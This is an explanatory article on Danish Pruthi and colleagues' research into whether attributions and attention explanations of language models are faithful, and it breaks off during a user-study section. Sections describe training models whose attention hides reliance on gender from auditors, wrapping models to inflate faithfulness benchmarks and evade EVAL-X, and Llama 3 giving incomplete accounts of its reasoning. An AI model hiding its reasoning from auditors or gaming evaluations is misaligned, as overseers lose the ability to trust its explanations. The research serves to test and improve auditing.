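# Danish Pruthi's research on whether explanations of language models can be trusted

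## What is an explanation of a model for, and what would make it trustworthy?

Neural networks that process language can sort reviews into positive and negative or answer questions about a passage, but nobody can tell from the millions of numbers inside them why a given input produced a given output. Researchers have therefore developed explanations, which are pieces of information that accompany a model's prediction and are supposed to show why the model made it. For text, the most common kind highlights some of the words in the input. There are hundreds of techniques for producing such explanations, but having many techniques does not make the explanations trustworthy.

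Danish Pruthi, a computer scientist now at the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) in Bangalore, has worked on that problem with colleagues since 2019. Pruthi earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University under Graham Neubig and Zachary Lipton. Lipton co-wrote five of the six papers introduced here, and Neubig co-wrote four. Pruthi has since moved partly to other subjects, such as how well AI models represent different countries and cultures. IISc's *Danish Pruthi (CDS) selected as AI2050 Early Career Fellow* describes a fellowship project on that topic.

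The series opens with *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, in which Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained models whose explanations hid what the models relied on. In late 2020, *Weakly- and Semi-supervised Evidence Extraction* (Pruthi, Dhingra and colleagues, 2020) addressed the narrower job of helping a reader check an answer, and *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) proposed scoring an explanation by how much it helps a "student" learn to predict the outputs of the "teacher", the model being explained. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) reported a user study. *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2023) then tested explanations on people with a decision to make, and *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) showed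 how to inflate standard scores for explanations.

### How a word gets its score

The evidence paper uses the one-line film review "A horror movie that lacks cohesion" as an example, which a classifier labels "negative". An attribution is an explanation that scores or highlights the parts of the input that supposedly mattered for that prediction. Here it would score each of the six words, and a reader would typically see only the few with the highest scores. Attribution methods differ in how they obtain the scores.

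Many networks turn each word into a list of numbers, called its representation, and then combine the representations in a weighted average. The weights in this average are the attention weights. They sum to one, and the network computes them afresh for every input. A weight of 0.6 on "horror" doesn't necessarily mean that the model focused on that word. Pruthi and colleagues point out in the attention paper that the network usually averages representations from its last layer, and by then the representation at the position of "horror" also contains information from neighbouring words.

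The gradient for a word measures how sensitive the model's output is to small changes in the numbers that represent the word. It is the derivative of the log-probability of the predicted label with respect to those numbers, which gives one derivative per number. Researchers combine these into a single score, either by taking the length of the gradient vector (the gradient norm) or by multiplying the gradient with the representation and summing (gradient × input). The weakness of this approach is that gradients describe infinitesimal changes, while replacing one word with another, such as "horror" with "comedy", changes the numbers by a finite amount.

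Integrated gradients look further than the immediate neighbourhood. The method starts from a reference input x′ with no content, for instance all zeros, moves in a straight line to the actual review x, and accumulates the gradient on the way. For the i-th number in the input the score is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the model's output for the predicted label and α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the review. Summing over the numbers that represent a word gives the word's score. In practice a finite sum replaces the integral, and Pruthi and colleagues used 50 points along the line in their teacher-student experiments.

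LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) doesn't need access to the model's internals. It makes altered copies of the review ("A movie that lacks cohesion", "A horror movie that cohesion"), records the model's output on each, and fits a linear model to the results. Each word contributes a fixed amount to the linear model's output, and those amounts are the scores. LIME therefore describes a simple approximation of the model near one input, and the quality of that approximation depends on the samples. In the teacher-student paper, LIME used twice as many samples as the text had tokens (words or pieces of words), or about a dozen for a review of this length.

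### The methods disagree

Researchers offer all of these methods as ways to find the words that mattered, so ideally they would find roughly the same words. Pruthi and colleagues checked this on film-review sentiment by taking the top 10% of tokens according to each method and measuring the fraction that each pair of methods shared.

| Share of top tokens in common | Attention | Gradient norm | Integrated gradients | LIME |
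|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | – | 30% | 24% | 15% |
| Gradient norm | 30% | – | 22% | 13% |
| Integrated gradients | 24% | 22% | – | 16% |
| LIME | 15% | 13% | 16% | – |

Tokens picked at random share 10% with those selected by any method, so LIME's overlap with the other methods is barely above chance. Among the seven methods in the full comparison, integrated gradients and layer conductance overlap the most, at 49%. These two are closely related, since layer conductance applies the same integration to the neurons inside the network. The gradient norm and gradient × input share only 27%, even though both start from the same derivative.

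Low overlap does not show that any particular method is wrong. A long review may make its point in five places, so keeping only the top 10% of words can mean choosing almost arbitrarily among words with nearly equal scores. The methods also compute different things, since one may measure the effect of changing a word slightly and another the effect of deleting it. But a reader who sees only one method's highlights can't tell that another method would have picked mostly different words, or which of the two to believe.

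### Faithful or merely convincing

That person wants faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model reached its prediction. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece about natural language processing (NLP), Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on separating faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to people.

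The film review shows how a faithful explanation can differ from one that looks right. Horror films tend to get lower ratings than films of other genres, so a classifier can learn to count the word "horror" against a film. If this one did, an explanation that highlights "horror" would be faithful, but most readers would find it odd because being a horror film is no reason to call a film bad. An explanation that highlights "lacks cohesion" would look right to them but misrepresent how the model made its decision.

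Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a separate text generator trained on explanations people have written. It learns to produce reasons that sound human, but they may have nothing to do with the computation of the model being explained. They worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasons. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because an incoherent one would at least make the judge suspicious.

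They also think the field should stop treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation approximates the model and loses information, so on some inputs it will diverge from what the model did, and a critic who looks for a counterexample will find one. They argue that it is better to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, and whether it is faithful enough to be useful.

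### Without a purpose there is no test

In the teacher-student paper, Pruthi's group complains that the aims of explanations, and the way to evaluate them, often go unstated. Pruthi repeated the complaint almost word for word more than two years later in a seminar talk under the same title, *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, 2023).

An attribution method outputs scores that its inventors call importance. For a neural network, no independent list of the truly important words exists, so nobody can check whether the scores are right. Arora and colleagues observe that many authors have instead looked at a few examples to see whether the highlights matched their intuitions, and that few have asked what explanations enable people to do. If an explanation is meant to help people do something in particular, one can test it by comparing how well people do that with and without the explanation, but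 this test is impossible if the explanation has no specific purpose. The evidence paper adds, following earlier work by Lipton, that researchers want explanations to do so many different things that one method is unlikely to do them all.

The group's papers name at least four purposes, and success looks different for each.

Explanations can be used to audit models for bias, which motivated the attention paper. An earlier study by De-Arteaga and colleagues had examined the attention on words such as "she" and "he" to check for gender bias in models that guess occupations from biographies. Such an audit depends on knowing what the model used, and the attention paper showed that a developer can deliberately produce highlights that leave out pronouns the model relied on.

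Another purpose of an explanation is to help people predict the model. Someone who understands a model should be able to say what it will output on inputs they have not seen, which researchers call simulatability. The teacher-student test and the user study by Arora and colleagues both build on this idea.

Kim and colleagues want explanations to help people make decisions. Their users must pick which of several documents matches a query, much as an editor picks a reviewer for a submitted paper. They judge explanations by whether users make more correct matches in less time, not by whether users learn anything about the model. The evidence paper covers the fourth purpose, checking an answer.

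Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would do better at their task, even though every highlight misstates what the model relied on. So an explanation can be useful without being faithful. One can still judge explanations by their purpose, and count this system as a success at flagging doubtful answers and a failure at auditing. But the result then depends heavily on which purpose is chosen, and a researcher who picks an easy one can truthfully report that a false explanation works.

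### What people can and cannot judge

In the teacher-student paper, Pruthi and colleagues reject the idea of evaluating explanations by showing people several and asking which they prefer. Users can judge whether the highlighted words match their own idea of what should matter in a review, but they cannot easily tell whether those words drove the prediction, because they cannot see the computation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

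The same goes for a popular automatic test, which compares a method's highlights with passages that experts have marked as the reasons for a label. Arora and colleagues say that such comparisons capture only plausibility. They can even penalise accurate highlights. If the classifier really does mark films down for being horror films, an auditor would want to see the highlight on "horror", but it lowers the method's score because it doesn't match the experts' reasons.

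It is hard to stop judging explanations by their plausibility. Pruthi and colleagues reject user preference as a way to evaluate explanations, yet in the same paper they remark that, in a few examples they inspected, attention and integrated gradients highlight spans that convey the review's sentiment. This remark is about plausibility and doesn't affect their rankings, but a reader could easily take it as evidence for the methods.

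### When agreement with people is the right standard

Pruthi and colleagues do score highlights against human judgement when the highlights are meant as evidence, which they define as information that lets a user quickly verify that a prediction is correct. In a long clinical note, a single sentence may be enough to confirm a diagnosis. They can do this consistently because evidence in this sense depends on the task, not on which model makes the prediction, so people can mark it in advance and a program's choices can be right or wrong. For "A horror movie that lacks cohesion", no expert would mark "horror" as evidence for a negative label, even if the model relied on it heavily.

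The practical difficulty is that labels are plentiful and marked evidence is scarce. The paper therefore splits the joint probability of a label y and evidence e, given a document x, as

p(y, e | x) = p(y | x) × p(e | y, x)

The method classifies each document first and then extracts the evidence. The classifier can learn from every labelled document, and the extractor from the few that have their evidence marked. Earlier work commonly used the reverse order, extracting first and classifying from the extract. The classifier is BERT, a language model from Google. A second component, a conditional random field, tags each word as evidence or not, taking the tags of adjacent words into account.

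For sentiment in film reviews, the group had 25,000 labelled training examples and 1,200 with marked evidence. They measured how well the words each method picked matched the marked evidence, using an F1 score out of 100 that rewards finding marked words and penalizes picking unmarked ones. Taking the words with the most attention scored 27.7, training the attention to match the markings scored 43.1, and the new method scored 46.3. On a second task, spotting propaganda in news sentences, the three methods scored 27.4, 34.2 and 41.2. With fewer than 100 marked reviews, the trained attention did better than the new method on sentiment.

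So checking an answer calls for plausibility, or something close to it, and the F1 score is a reasonable measure of that, though only a proxy for the stated goal. The paper reports no trial in which people used the extracts to catch wrong predictions, and one of its examples suggests why such a trial would be worth running. The extractor takes the label as an input, so it can find support for either label in the same text. In one favourable review, it supports "negative" with "this movie is unfunny and dreadfully boring", which is the reviewer's summary of the newspaper critics' opinion, just before saying that they were wrong. A reader who saw only that span beside a mistaken "negative" label would probably accept the label. The paper suggests looking at the extracts for both labels when the classifier is unsure, which would help with this review if the classifier were unsure about it.

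## Can explanations, and the scores given to them, be made to mislead?

By 2019 many researchers were using attention weights to explain a network's predictions, but few had checked whether the weights really explained them. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if they did, words with high attention should also be important by other measures, and moving the attention to different words should change the prediction.

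Jain and Wallace's main test case was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions, carrying information from one word to the next. They compared its attention with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word in turn, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. On film reviews, the correlation was about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with deletion. In a simpler network that processes each word separately before averaging, attention and gradients correlated at about 0.65. Jain and Wallace suspected that recurrence lowered the correlation in the BiLSTM, because it makes the representation at each position depend on words throughout the review.

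For their second test, Jain and Wallace froze a trained model and overwrote its attention weights. One negative review contains the phrase "what a waste of time", and the model put much of its attention on "waste". They found other weights that shifted attention to "was" and left the output essentially unchanged. Even shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006, on a scale from 0 to 1. One exception was the hospital notes of patients with diabetes, where a few words settle the diagnosis and moving the attention did change the answer.

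Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but criticized the second experiment. A network computes its attention weights using parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had bypassed those parameters separately for each review, so no trained model had produced the alternative weights. The average review in the data has 179 words, which the model reduces to one number, so it is unsurprising that some other weighting gives the same number. They also saw no reason why an explanation had to be the only possible one.

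Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete models to match an ordinary model's predictions while making their attention weights as different from that model's as possible. This worked, although the weights were less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace had found. On film reviews, one such model scored 0.906 on the F1 measure (here out of 1), against 0.902 for the original. This result supports Jain and Wallace, but Wiegreffe and Pinter also imposed each set of weights on a simple network that processes every word in isolation. That network scored 0.905 with the ordinary model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with the weights of a model trained to differ. They took this as evidence that ordinary attention picks up something real about which words matter.

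It probably does, but the test measures which words are useful for the task. A word can help distinguish good reviews from bad ones even if this BiLSTM didn't use it, so the result doesn't establish faithfulness. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that their trained counterexamples should worry anyone who wants attention to provide the one faithful explanation of a model, though they write that people who only want plausible explanations can keep using it.

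### Hiding a word from an auditor

Pruthi and colleagues, who were working on the problem at the same time, agreed that Jain and Wallace's weights would never have fooled anyone, because no model produced them. To find out what a developer with something to hide could do, Pruthi's team chose the words to hide in advance and trained models to put little attention on them. An auditor who inspected the finished model would then see weights that the model actually produced.

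One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. Most surgeons in the data were men, and the group removed nine in ten of the female surgeons and male physicians, which made gender words a strong clue. A BiLSTM reached 96.4% accuracy with the gender words and 93.3% without them. Trained normally, it gave those words 50.3% of its attention. After the altered training, it gave them under 0.1%, but its accuracy stayed at 96.4%. A model that ignored gender should have dropped to around 93.3%, so this one was still using gender.

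Three percentage points is a narrow gap to base that inference on, but the gap is much wider on another task. The group labelled Wikipedia biographies as male or female purely by their pronouns. Without the pronouns, a BiLSTM classified 63.3% of the biographies correctly. The altered model classified 100% correctly, with less than a millionth of a percent of its attention on the pronouns.

The method sometimes reduced accuracy. In the sentiment task, the group appended a random Wikipedia sentence to each film review and tried to keep the models' attention off the review itself, which made up nearly half the text and contained all the evidence of sentiment. The BiLSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to about 61%, and a simpler model without recurrence fell from 70.7% to 48.4%, which is no better than guessing. BERT, a much larger model, stayed above 90%. The group speculates that the smaller models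 had too few parameters to stay accurate while keeping attention on the review low.

### Why a small weight can go with a large influence

Written out, the weighted average that an attention layer computes is

α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

where αᵢ is the weight and hᵢ the representation (a vector) at position i. Anyone who reads αᵢ as the importance of word i assumes that hᵢ contains that word and nothing else, and that the vectors all have about the same length. Both assumptions can fail.

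Pruthi and colleagues tested how much a BiLSTM mixes information between neighbouring words by setting the altered gender model's attention on pronouns to exactly zero. The model still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly, because information from the pronouns had moved into the representations of neighbouring words. The simpler model cannot pass information between words before the attention layer, and its accuracy fell to about 50% in the same test.

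That model had kept its accuracy in a different way. A word's contribution is its weight times its vector, so a weight of 0.01 on a vector of length 100 contributes as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1. During the altered training, the vectors for pronouns grew much longer, which made up for their small weights. An auditor could correct for this with a method by Kobayashi and colleagues, mentioned in *Order in the Court* (2021), that takes the length of the vectors into account. The method would reveal the long vectors, but it can't recover a pronoun whose information is already in the next word's vector.

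An auditor can't expect every model to use the same workaround. On tasks such as copying or reversing a sequence, models that differed only in their random starting point learned different workarounds. Some shifted their attention one or two positions away from the right word, and others put all of it on the first position.

### What three readers made of it

Pruthi and colleagues tested whether the altered highlights would deceive people by showing three graduate students 50 biographies for each kind of highlighting and asking whether gender had influenced the prediction. The students answered yes for 66% of the predictions with ordinary attention and for none with altered attention, although both models relied on gender. After each batch, they also rated how well the highlights captured what drove the predictions, on a scale from 1 to 4. The average rating was 3.00 for ordinary attention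 and 2.67 for altered attention.

With three raters, the scores total nine points against eight, so the study can't be used to estimate how much the alteration reduces trust, or how often it would fool a professional auditor. The 0% was also almost inevitable, since the students had little to go on besides the highlights, and highlights without pronouns give no reason to suspect that the model uses gender. A model trained by Wiegreffe and Pinter's method hid gender equally well, but its highlights scored only 1.00 for trust, because in most examples nearly all the attention fell on a single uninformative word. The group's own method leaves attention on words like "medicine", which a reader expects to matter.

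### Does this say anything about honest models?

Someone who trains a model in the normal way can fairly object that none of this applies to them, and the paper's results give that objection some support. The normally trained BiLSTM put half of its attention on gender words, which made up 6.5% of the text, and the students noticed the bias in most cases. Attention also did well in the group's later teacher-student test.

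Pruthi and colleagues answer that even if ordinary attention is informative, people can rely on it only if they know what objective the model was trained on. This seems right for an outside auditor, who gets a finished model from a company that may want to hide something and can't tell from the weights how it was trained. But a developer debugging their own model knows the objective, so the answer doesn't settle whether they can rely on attention. The relevant evidence for that case is the weak correlations Jain and Wallace found in normally trained models, and researchers still disagree about it. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), some later researchers argue that whether attention is informative depends heavily on the task.

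### Raising the score and leaving the explanation alone

If highlights can mislead, the obvious remedy is to score them for faithfulness and discard the ones that do badly. Two widely used scores come from a benchmark called ERASER, a shared collection of datasets and measures that DeYoung and colleagues assembled. Write f(ŷ | x) for the model's confidence in its predicted label ŷ when it sees the text x, e for the highlighted words, and x∖e for the text without them. In the version that Hsia and colleagues use, where higher is better for both,

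sufficiency = f(ŷ | e) − f(ŷ | x)

comprehensiveness = f(ŷ | x) − f(ŷ | x∖e)

If the highlights are good, the model's confidence should stay high when it is given only the highlighted words and fall when they are removed. Hsia and colleagues give the example of a short review, "I like this movie. The acting is great.", which a model classifies as positive with confidence 0.7. Without the highlighted words its confidence is 0.4, so comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. If its confidence without them were 0, comprehensiveness would be 0.7, the highest possible for this review, even though the highlights and the prediction on the full review would be unchanged.

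This is possible because both scores depend on the model's output on fragments of text, which a program can easily tell from real reviews. If the highlights in "A horror movie that lacks cohesion" are the last two words, the scores require the model's output on "lacks cohesion" and on "A horror movie that". Hsia and colleagues trained a detector to tell full reviews, highlights and leftovers apart, and wrapped it around an existing model. The wrapped model handles full reviews as before, but it reports full confidence in the label when given only the highlights and none when given only the leftovers.

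The table gives the results on film reviews, where the highlights were the top 10% of words by each method.

| Highlights from | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, wrapped | Sufficiency, original | Sufficiency, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random choice | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.06 | 0.12 |

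Words picked at random, without reference to the model, end up with a comprehensiveness of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for LIME, the best unmodified method. Sufficiency barely changed for the three real methods, mainly because the original model was already 86% confident on average when it saw only the highlights, which left little room for an increase. Comprehensiveness had much more room to rise because the model was still 78% confident without the highlights.

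The F1 score for the predictions stayed at 92.4 out of 100. On two of the other four datasets it fell in some cases, by at most 1.5 points, presumably because the detector mistook some full texts for fragments.

The wrapped model's confidence does collapse when the highlighted words are removed, so the score correctly describes how the model treats fragments. But people want to know how it treats whole reviews. The score is evidence of that only if the model handles fragments and whole reviews in the same way, which computing the score doesn't test.

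Hsia and colleagues also tested EVAL-X, a measure that Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues designed in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) to detect encoding. Encoding occurs when the program that picks the highlights has already predicted the label and signals it through its choice of words, for example by highlighting a full stop in every positive review and a comma in every negative one. EVAL-X uses a separate network to predict the label from the highlighted words. That network is trained only on random fragments, so it should not have learned such a code. Hsia and colleagues avoided detection by highlighting the words most typical of the predicted label in the training data. With ten words highlighted, the evaluator was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the model. They had counted only a drop of more than 10% as detection, so this one was too small to qualify.

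### Does it matter if nobody cheats?

Hsia and colleagues think this result matters to anyone using the scores as a benchmark, not just as a security concern, even though few researchers would wrap a model in a detector to win a comparison. People publish benchmarks so that others will try to raise the score, and that effort is useful only if raising the score requires real improvement. Their example is ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, where lowering the error rate took actual advances in computer vision, whereas comprehensiveness can rise without any real improvement.

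Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, describe how scores can mislead even when nobody is dishonest. They use a version of comprehensiveness that removes words one at a time, most important first, and averages the drops in output. Suppose two models each compute a weighted sum of four inputs, all equal to 1. The first model's weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second's are 0.0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. In models this simple, the weights are the true importances, so an explanation that lists them is perfectly faithful. Removing the inputs in order lowers the first model's output by a total of 0.4, then 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. For the second model the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. The second explanation scores higher only because its model relies on fewer inputs.

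The same happens in trained networks. On short customer reviews, the best score any ordering of the words could achieve was around 0.3 for one network and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared such scores across models, some to argue that a new way of training makes models easier to explain. They propose finding the lowest and highest achievable scores for each model and text, and reporting where the explanation falls between them.

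This correction often changed the ranking of models but mostly preserved the ranking of methods within a single model. For news topics, the rank correlation between the old and new comprehensiveness scores was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for methods. So comparing LIME with attention on one untouched model is more reliable than comparing two models. But the corrected score is still computed from texts with words masked out, so it has the same weakness.

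### Repairs since 2023

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), one of whom helped design EVAL-X, defend it directly in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. Under their more exact definition, an explanation encodes the label if knowing which words it selected helps to predict the label beyond what those words reveal by themselves. They prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never does this. But explanations usually have to be short, and a short one may be unable to reach that score. Below it, an explanation that encodes the label can score higher than one that doesn't.

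Puli and colleagues' replacement, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for the amount of encoding, and they prove that a large enough penalty ranks every clean explanation above every encoding one. The proof assumes exact probabilities, but in practice trained networks have to estimate them, and Puli and colleagues warn that bad estimates lead to mistakes. Someone could exploit such mistakes, since Hsia and colleagues' second trick was to train copies of the EVAL-X evaluator and search for words that the copies associate with the desired label.

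Puli and colleagues also used the new measure on explanations written by Llama 3, a language model from Meta. They gave it reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed by either "that is it" or an instruction to swap the adjectives. They asked it for the sentiment and every word it had based its answer on. In more than 70% of cases, Llama 3 listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the sentence that determined which one applied, so a reader would conclude that only the adjective mattered.

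Researchers still use the older scores. *CID* (2025) uses sufficiency and comprehensiveness to rank its new attribution method as more faithful than competing methods. *Noiser* (2025) uses softer versions, which randomly mask part of each word's representation in proportion to the word's score. This takes the whole ranking into account instead of only the top words, but the masked inputs are still unlike anything the model normally receives. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) finds the same problem with images, where a deliberately absurd attribution method called Fake-CAM can beat leading methods on existing measures. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026) still calls faithfulness "an open validation problem", because conclusions about it vary across tasks and models.

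Researchers can now prove theorems about whether a measure withstands optimisation. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025), a paper on language models that explain their own answers, defines a measure as gameable to the extent that explanations can score well on it while being statistically independent of what affected the answer. It applies this definition to the counterfactual test, in which a researcher alters the input and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions the alteration. The test is completely gameable on every dataset, because explanations that always mention the altered part get a perfect score.

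## How can one tell whether an explanation helps?

ERASER's scores are easy to inflate because they depend on how a model responds to fragments of text. In their teacher-student paper, Pruthi and colleagues instead measure whether someone who has studied a model's explanations predicts its outputs better than someone who hasn't.

Their example is graduate admissions. A committee, the teacher, accepts or rejects applications by undisclosed criteria. A future applicant, the student, collects past applications and their outcomes and tries to predict the committee's decisions on new ones. If each past decision came with an informative explanation, an applicant who studied the explanations should predict better than one who saw only the outcomes. An explanation such as "We received far too many applications" would not help, because it could accompany any rejection.

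When the teacher is a network that classifies film reviews, the test goes like this:

1. The researcher runs the teacher on a set of reviews and records its predictions. The correct labels play no part, so a good student has to reproduce the teacher's mistakes too.
2. One student model learns from the reviews and the predictions alone.
3. An identical student model learns from the same reviews and predictions plus the teacher's explanations.
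4. Both students predict the teacher's output on new reviews, without seeing any explanations.

A student's simulation accuracy is the share of unseen inputs on which it agrees with the teacher:

A(S, T) = Eₓ[ 1{f_S(x) = f_T(x)} ]

Here f_S(x) and f_T(x) are the outputs of the student and the teacher on input x, the term in brackets is 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't, and E is the average over new inputs. The value of the explanations is the simulation accuracy of the student trained with them minus that of the student trained without them.

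Pruthi and colleagues tried two ways of training the student network on highlighted words. Attention regularisation penalises the student when its attention differs from the highlights, and multitask learning trains it to predict the highlights as well as the label. They first tested both methods with people as the teachers. With 600 reviews that people had labelled and highlighted, attention regularisation raised the student's accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5%. Multitask learning gave no benefit until there were 900 reviews. The student did steadily worse as they randomly removed more of the human highlights.

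### Why the student loses the explanations before the test

A program could highlight the first tenth of a review whenever the model's prediction is positive, and the next tenth whenever it is negative. A student who sees those highlights during the test could read off the prediction every time without learning anything about how the model reaches it, a problem called label leakage. According to Pruthi and colleagues, such highlights would get a perfect score in an earlier test by Treviso and Martins, which lets the student see explanations throughout.

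Honest explanations can also leak the model's prediction. Highlighting "lacks cohesion", for example, tells most readers that the prediction was negative. In 2020, Hase and colleagues tried to correct for this by separating the examples where the explanation alone gives away the prediction from those where it doesn't, measuring the benefit in each group, and averaging the two. Pruthi and colleagues object that this average is undefined if every explanation leaks, and can be high even if all but one do.

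A simpler fix is to remove the explanations before the test. If the explanations contain a code for the label, that code then reveals only the labels of old reviews, which the student already has.

An "explanation" that listed all the teacher's weights would let the student copy the teacher exactly. Pruthi and colleagues rule this out by allowing only formats that people can read, such as highlighted words, and by using students whose architecture differs from the teacher's.

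### What the student models learned

The teacher in the main experiment was a BERT model that classified 93.5% of film reviews correctly. Each attribution method highlighted the 10% of words it ranked highest. The table shows simulation accuracy for two of the students: a BERT-base model that learned by attention regularisation from 2,000 reviews, and a BiLSTM that learned by multitask learning from 4,000.

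| Highlights | BERT-base student | BiLSTM student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 71.1% |
| Random words | 92.4% | 75.8% |
| Trivial (position gives away the label) | 88.3% | 77.4% |
| LIME | 92.6% | 77.1% |
| Gradient norm | 92.4% | 77.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 93.6% | 78.8% |
| Attention | 95.2% | 78.1% |

For the BERT-base student, attention explanations reduced disagreements with the teacher by about a third. Integrated gradients helped a little, LIME did not help, and the trivial highlights made disagreements noticeably more common.

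The BiLSTM results are less reassuring. Trivial highlights beat training without explanations by more than six points, although Pruthi and colleagues write that they do not beat it. Even random highlights, which contain no information about the teacher, added almost five points. Presumably the extra prediction task helps a small network learn, whatever the highlights contain. If so, random highlights are the fairer baseline, and the benefit of attention shrinks from 7.0 points to 2.3. With 8,000 reviews, trivial highlights had almost no advantage left (85.7% against 85.1% without explanations), whereas attention reached 88.3%.

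The benefit also depends on how many of the teacher's answers the student learns from. On a question-answering task, explanations raised the student's F1 score by 7.9 points when it had 250 examples but did not raise it when it had 16,000. The test therefore measures how much explanations help a particular student with a particular amount of data.

The ranking of methods depends more on the kind of student and the way it learns than on its technical settings. Pruthi and colleagues measured agreement between rankings on a scale from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). Agreement averaged 0.95 when they changed only the technical settings of one BiLSTM student, and 0.52 when they changed the kind of student or the way it learned. Agreement with the rankings from sufficiency and comprehensiveness averaged 0.39. LIME came first on both of those scores, probably because it learns from altered texts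 much like the ones used to compute them.

Different versions of the new test agree with each other only somewhat better (0.52) than they agree with the scores the test was supposed to improve on (0.39). Pruthi and colleagues recommend averaging over a varied set of students and, where possible, checking the result with the explanations' intended users.

### Is attention trustworthy after all?

Attention's good result here is consistent with the group's earlier work on deceptive models, because nobody had tried to manipulate the BERT teacher's attention. Attention can be informative in an ordinary model without being a safeguard against a developer who wants to hide something.

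An auditor could run the teacher-student test on the suspect model. Highlights that leave out the pronouns a model relies on should be of little help to the student. But Pruthi and colleagues didn't try the test on a doctored model, so their work doesn't show whether the test would expose one.

A good score doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful either, even for an ordinary model. The teacher is right about 93.5% of the time, so anything that makes a student better at recognising sentiment will usually make it better at predicting the teacher. Highlighting "lacks cohesion" might help a student tell bad reviews from good ones even if the teacher classified the review as negative because of the word "horror".

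### Training explanations to teach

*Learning to Scaffold* (Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues, 2022), which Pruthi co-wrote, turned the test into a training method. Models like BERT compute many sets of attention weights in parallel, in components called heads, and researchers usually average the heads or pick some by hand. This method instead learns how much each head should count. A student takes a training step using the current explanations, and the method then adjusts how much each head counts so that the student would agree more with the teacher on reviews without explanations. These two steps repeat, while the teacher stays unchanged.

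With 2,000 film reviews, the median student agreed with the teacher 84.8% of the time without explanations and 92.8% with learned explanations. Attention from the last layer alone did nearly as well, at 91.5%. But with only 500 reviews, last-layer attention did slightly worse than no explanation, while the learned explanations still reached 91.5%. On images, agreement rose much less, from 85.2% to 86.0% with the most training data.

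Integrated gradients came second to attention for the BERT-base student above, but here they did worse than no explanation with 1,000 or more reviews. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that this may be because they gave the student the scores for all words instead of only the top 10%. If the ranking depends on such details, it is hard to use as general advice about which method to pick.

The learned highlights also matched human ones better than those from the fixed methods did. For images, three volunteers ranked four explanations by how closely each resembled the way they would explain the decision themselves, and the learned ones came first. That is evidence of plausibility, but the volunteers never had to predict the model's output. Fernandes and colleagues caution against judging the quality of explanations by simulatability alone.

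### Do people learn from highlights?

Pruthi and colleagues also tried the test on 30 crowdworkers. Each worker saw 40 film reviews with the model's predictions and explanations, then guessed its predictions on 20 more without explanations. The researchers picked reviews so that the model was wrong on half of them, because otherwise workers could do well by judging the sentiment themselves. Workers who had seen highlights from LIME guessed right 68% of the time, compared with 69% for attention and 75% for random highlights.

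None of the differences was statistically significant, though with ten workers per group only a large effect would have been. Still, the result does not support the idea that what helps a student model will also help a person. A network can learn from thousands of examples, while people already have firm ideas about what makes a review negative.

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, propose building the simulated student around a specific human study. They train a model to answer the same question as a participant, from the same information, and use the results to decide which explanations are worth testing on people. In the cases they examined, when one explanation was much better than another for the simulated user, it was also much better for real users. They don't claim this can replace human studies, since the simulated user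 lacks human biases. It also sees the explanations during the test, so leakage becomes possible again.

### Editing reviews to change a model's mind

Arora and colleagues suspected that predicting a model's output is too hard for people after a few examples, and that an easier task might reveal what they had learned. They recruited 173 people to work with models that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. The BERT model was right 89.8% of the time, but people are right only about 60% of the time, so participants would have few ideas of their own to interfere.

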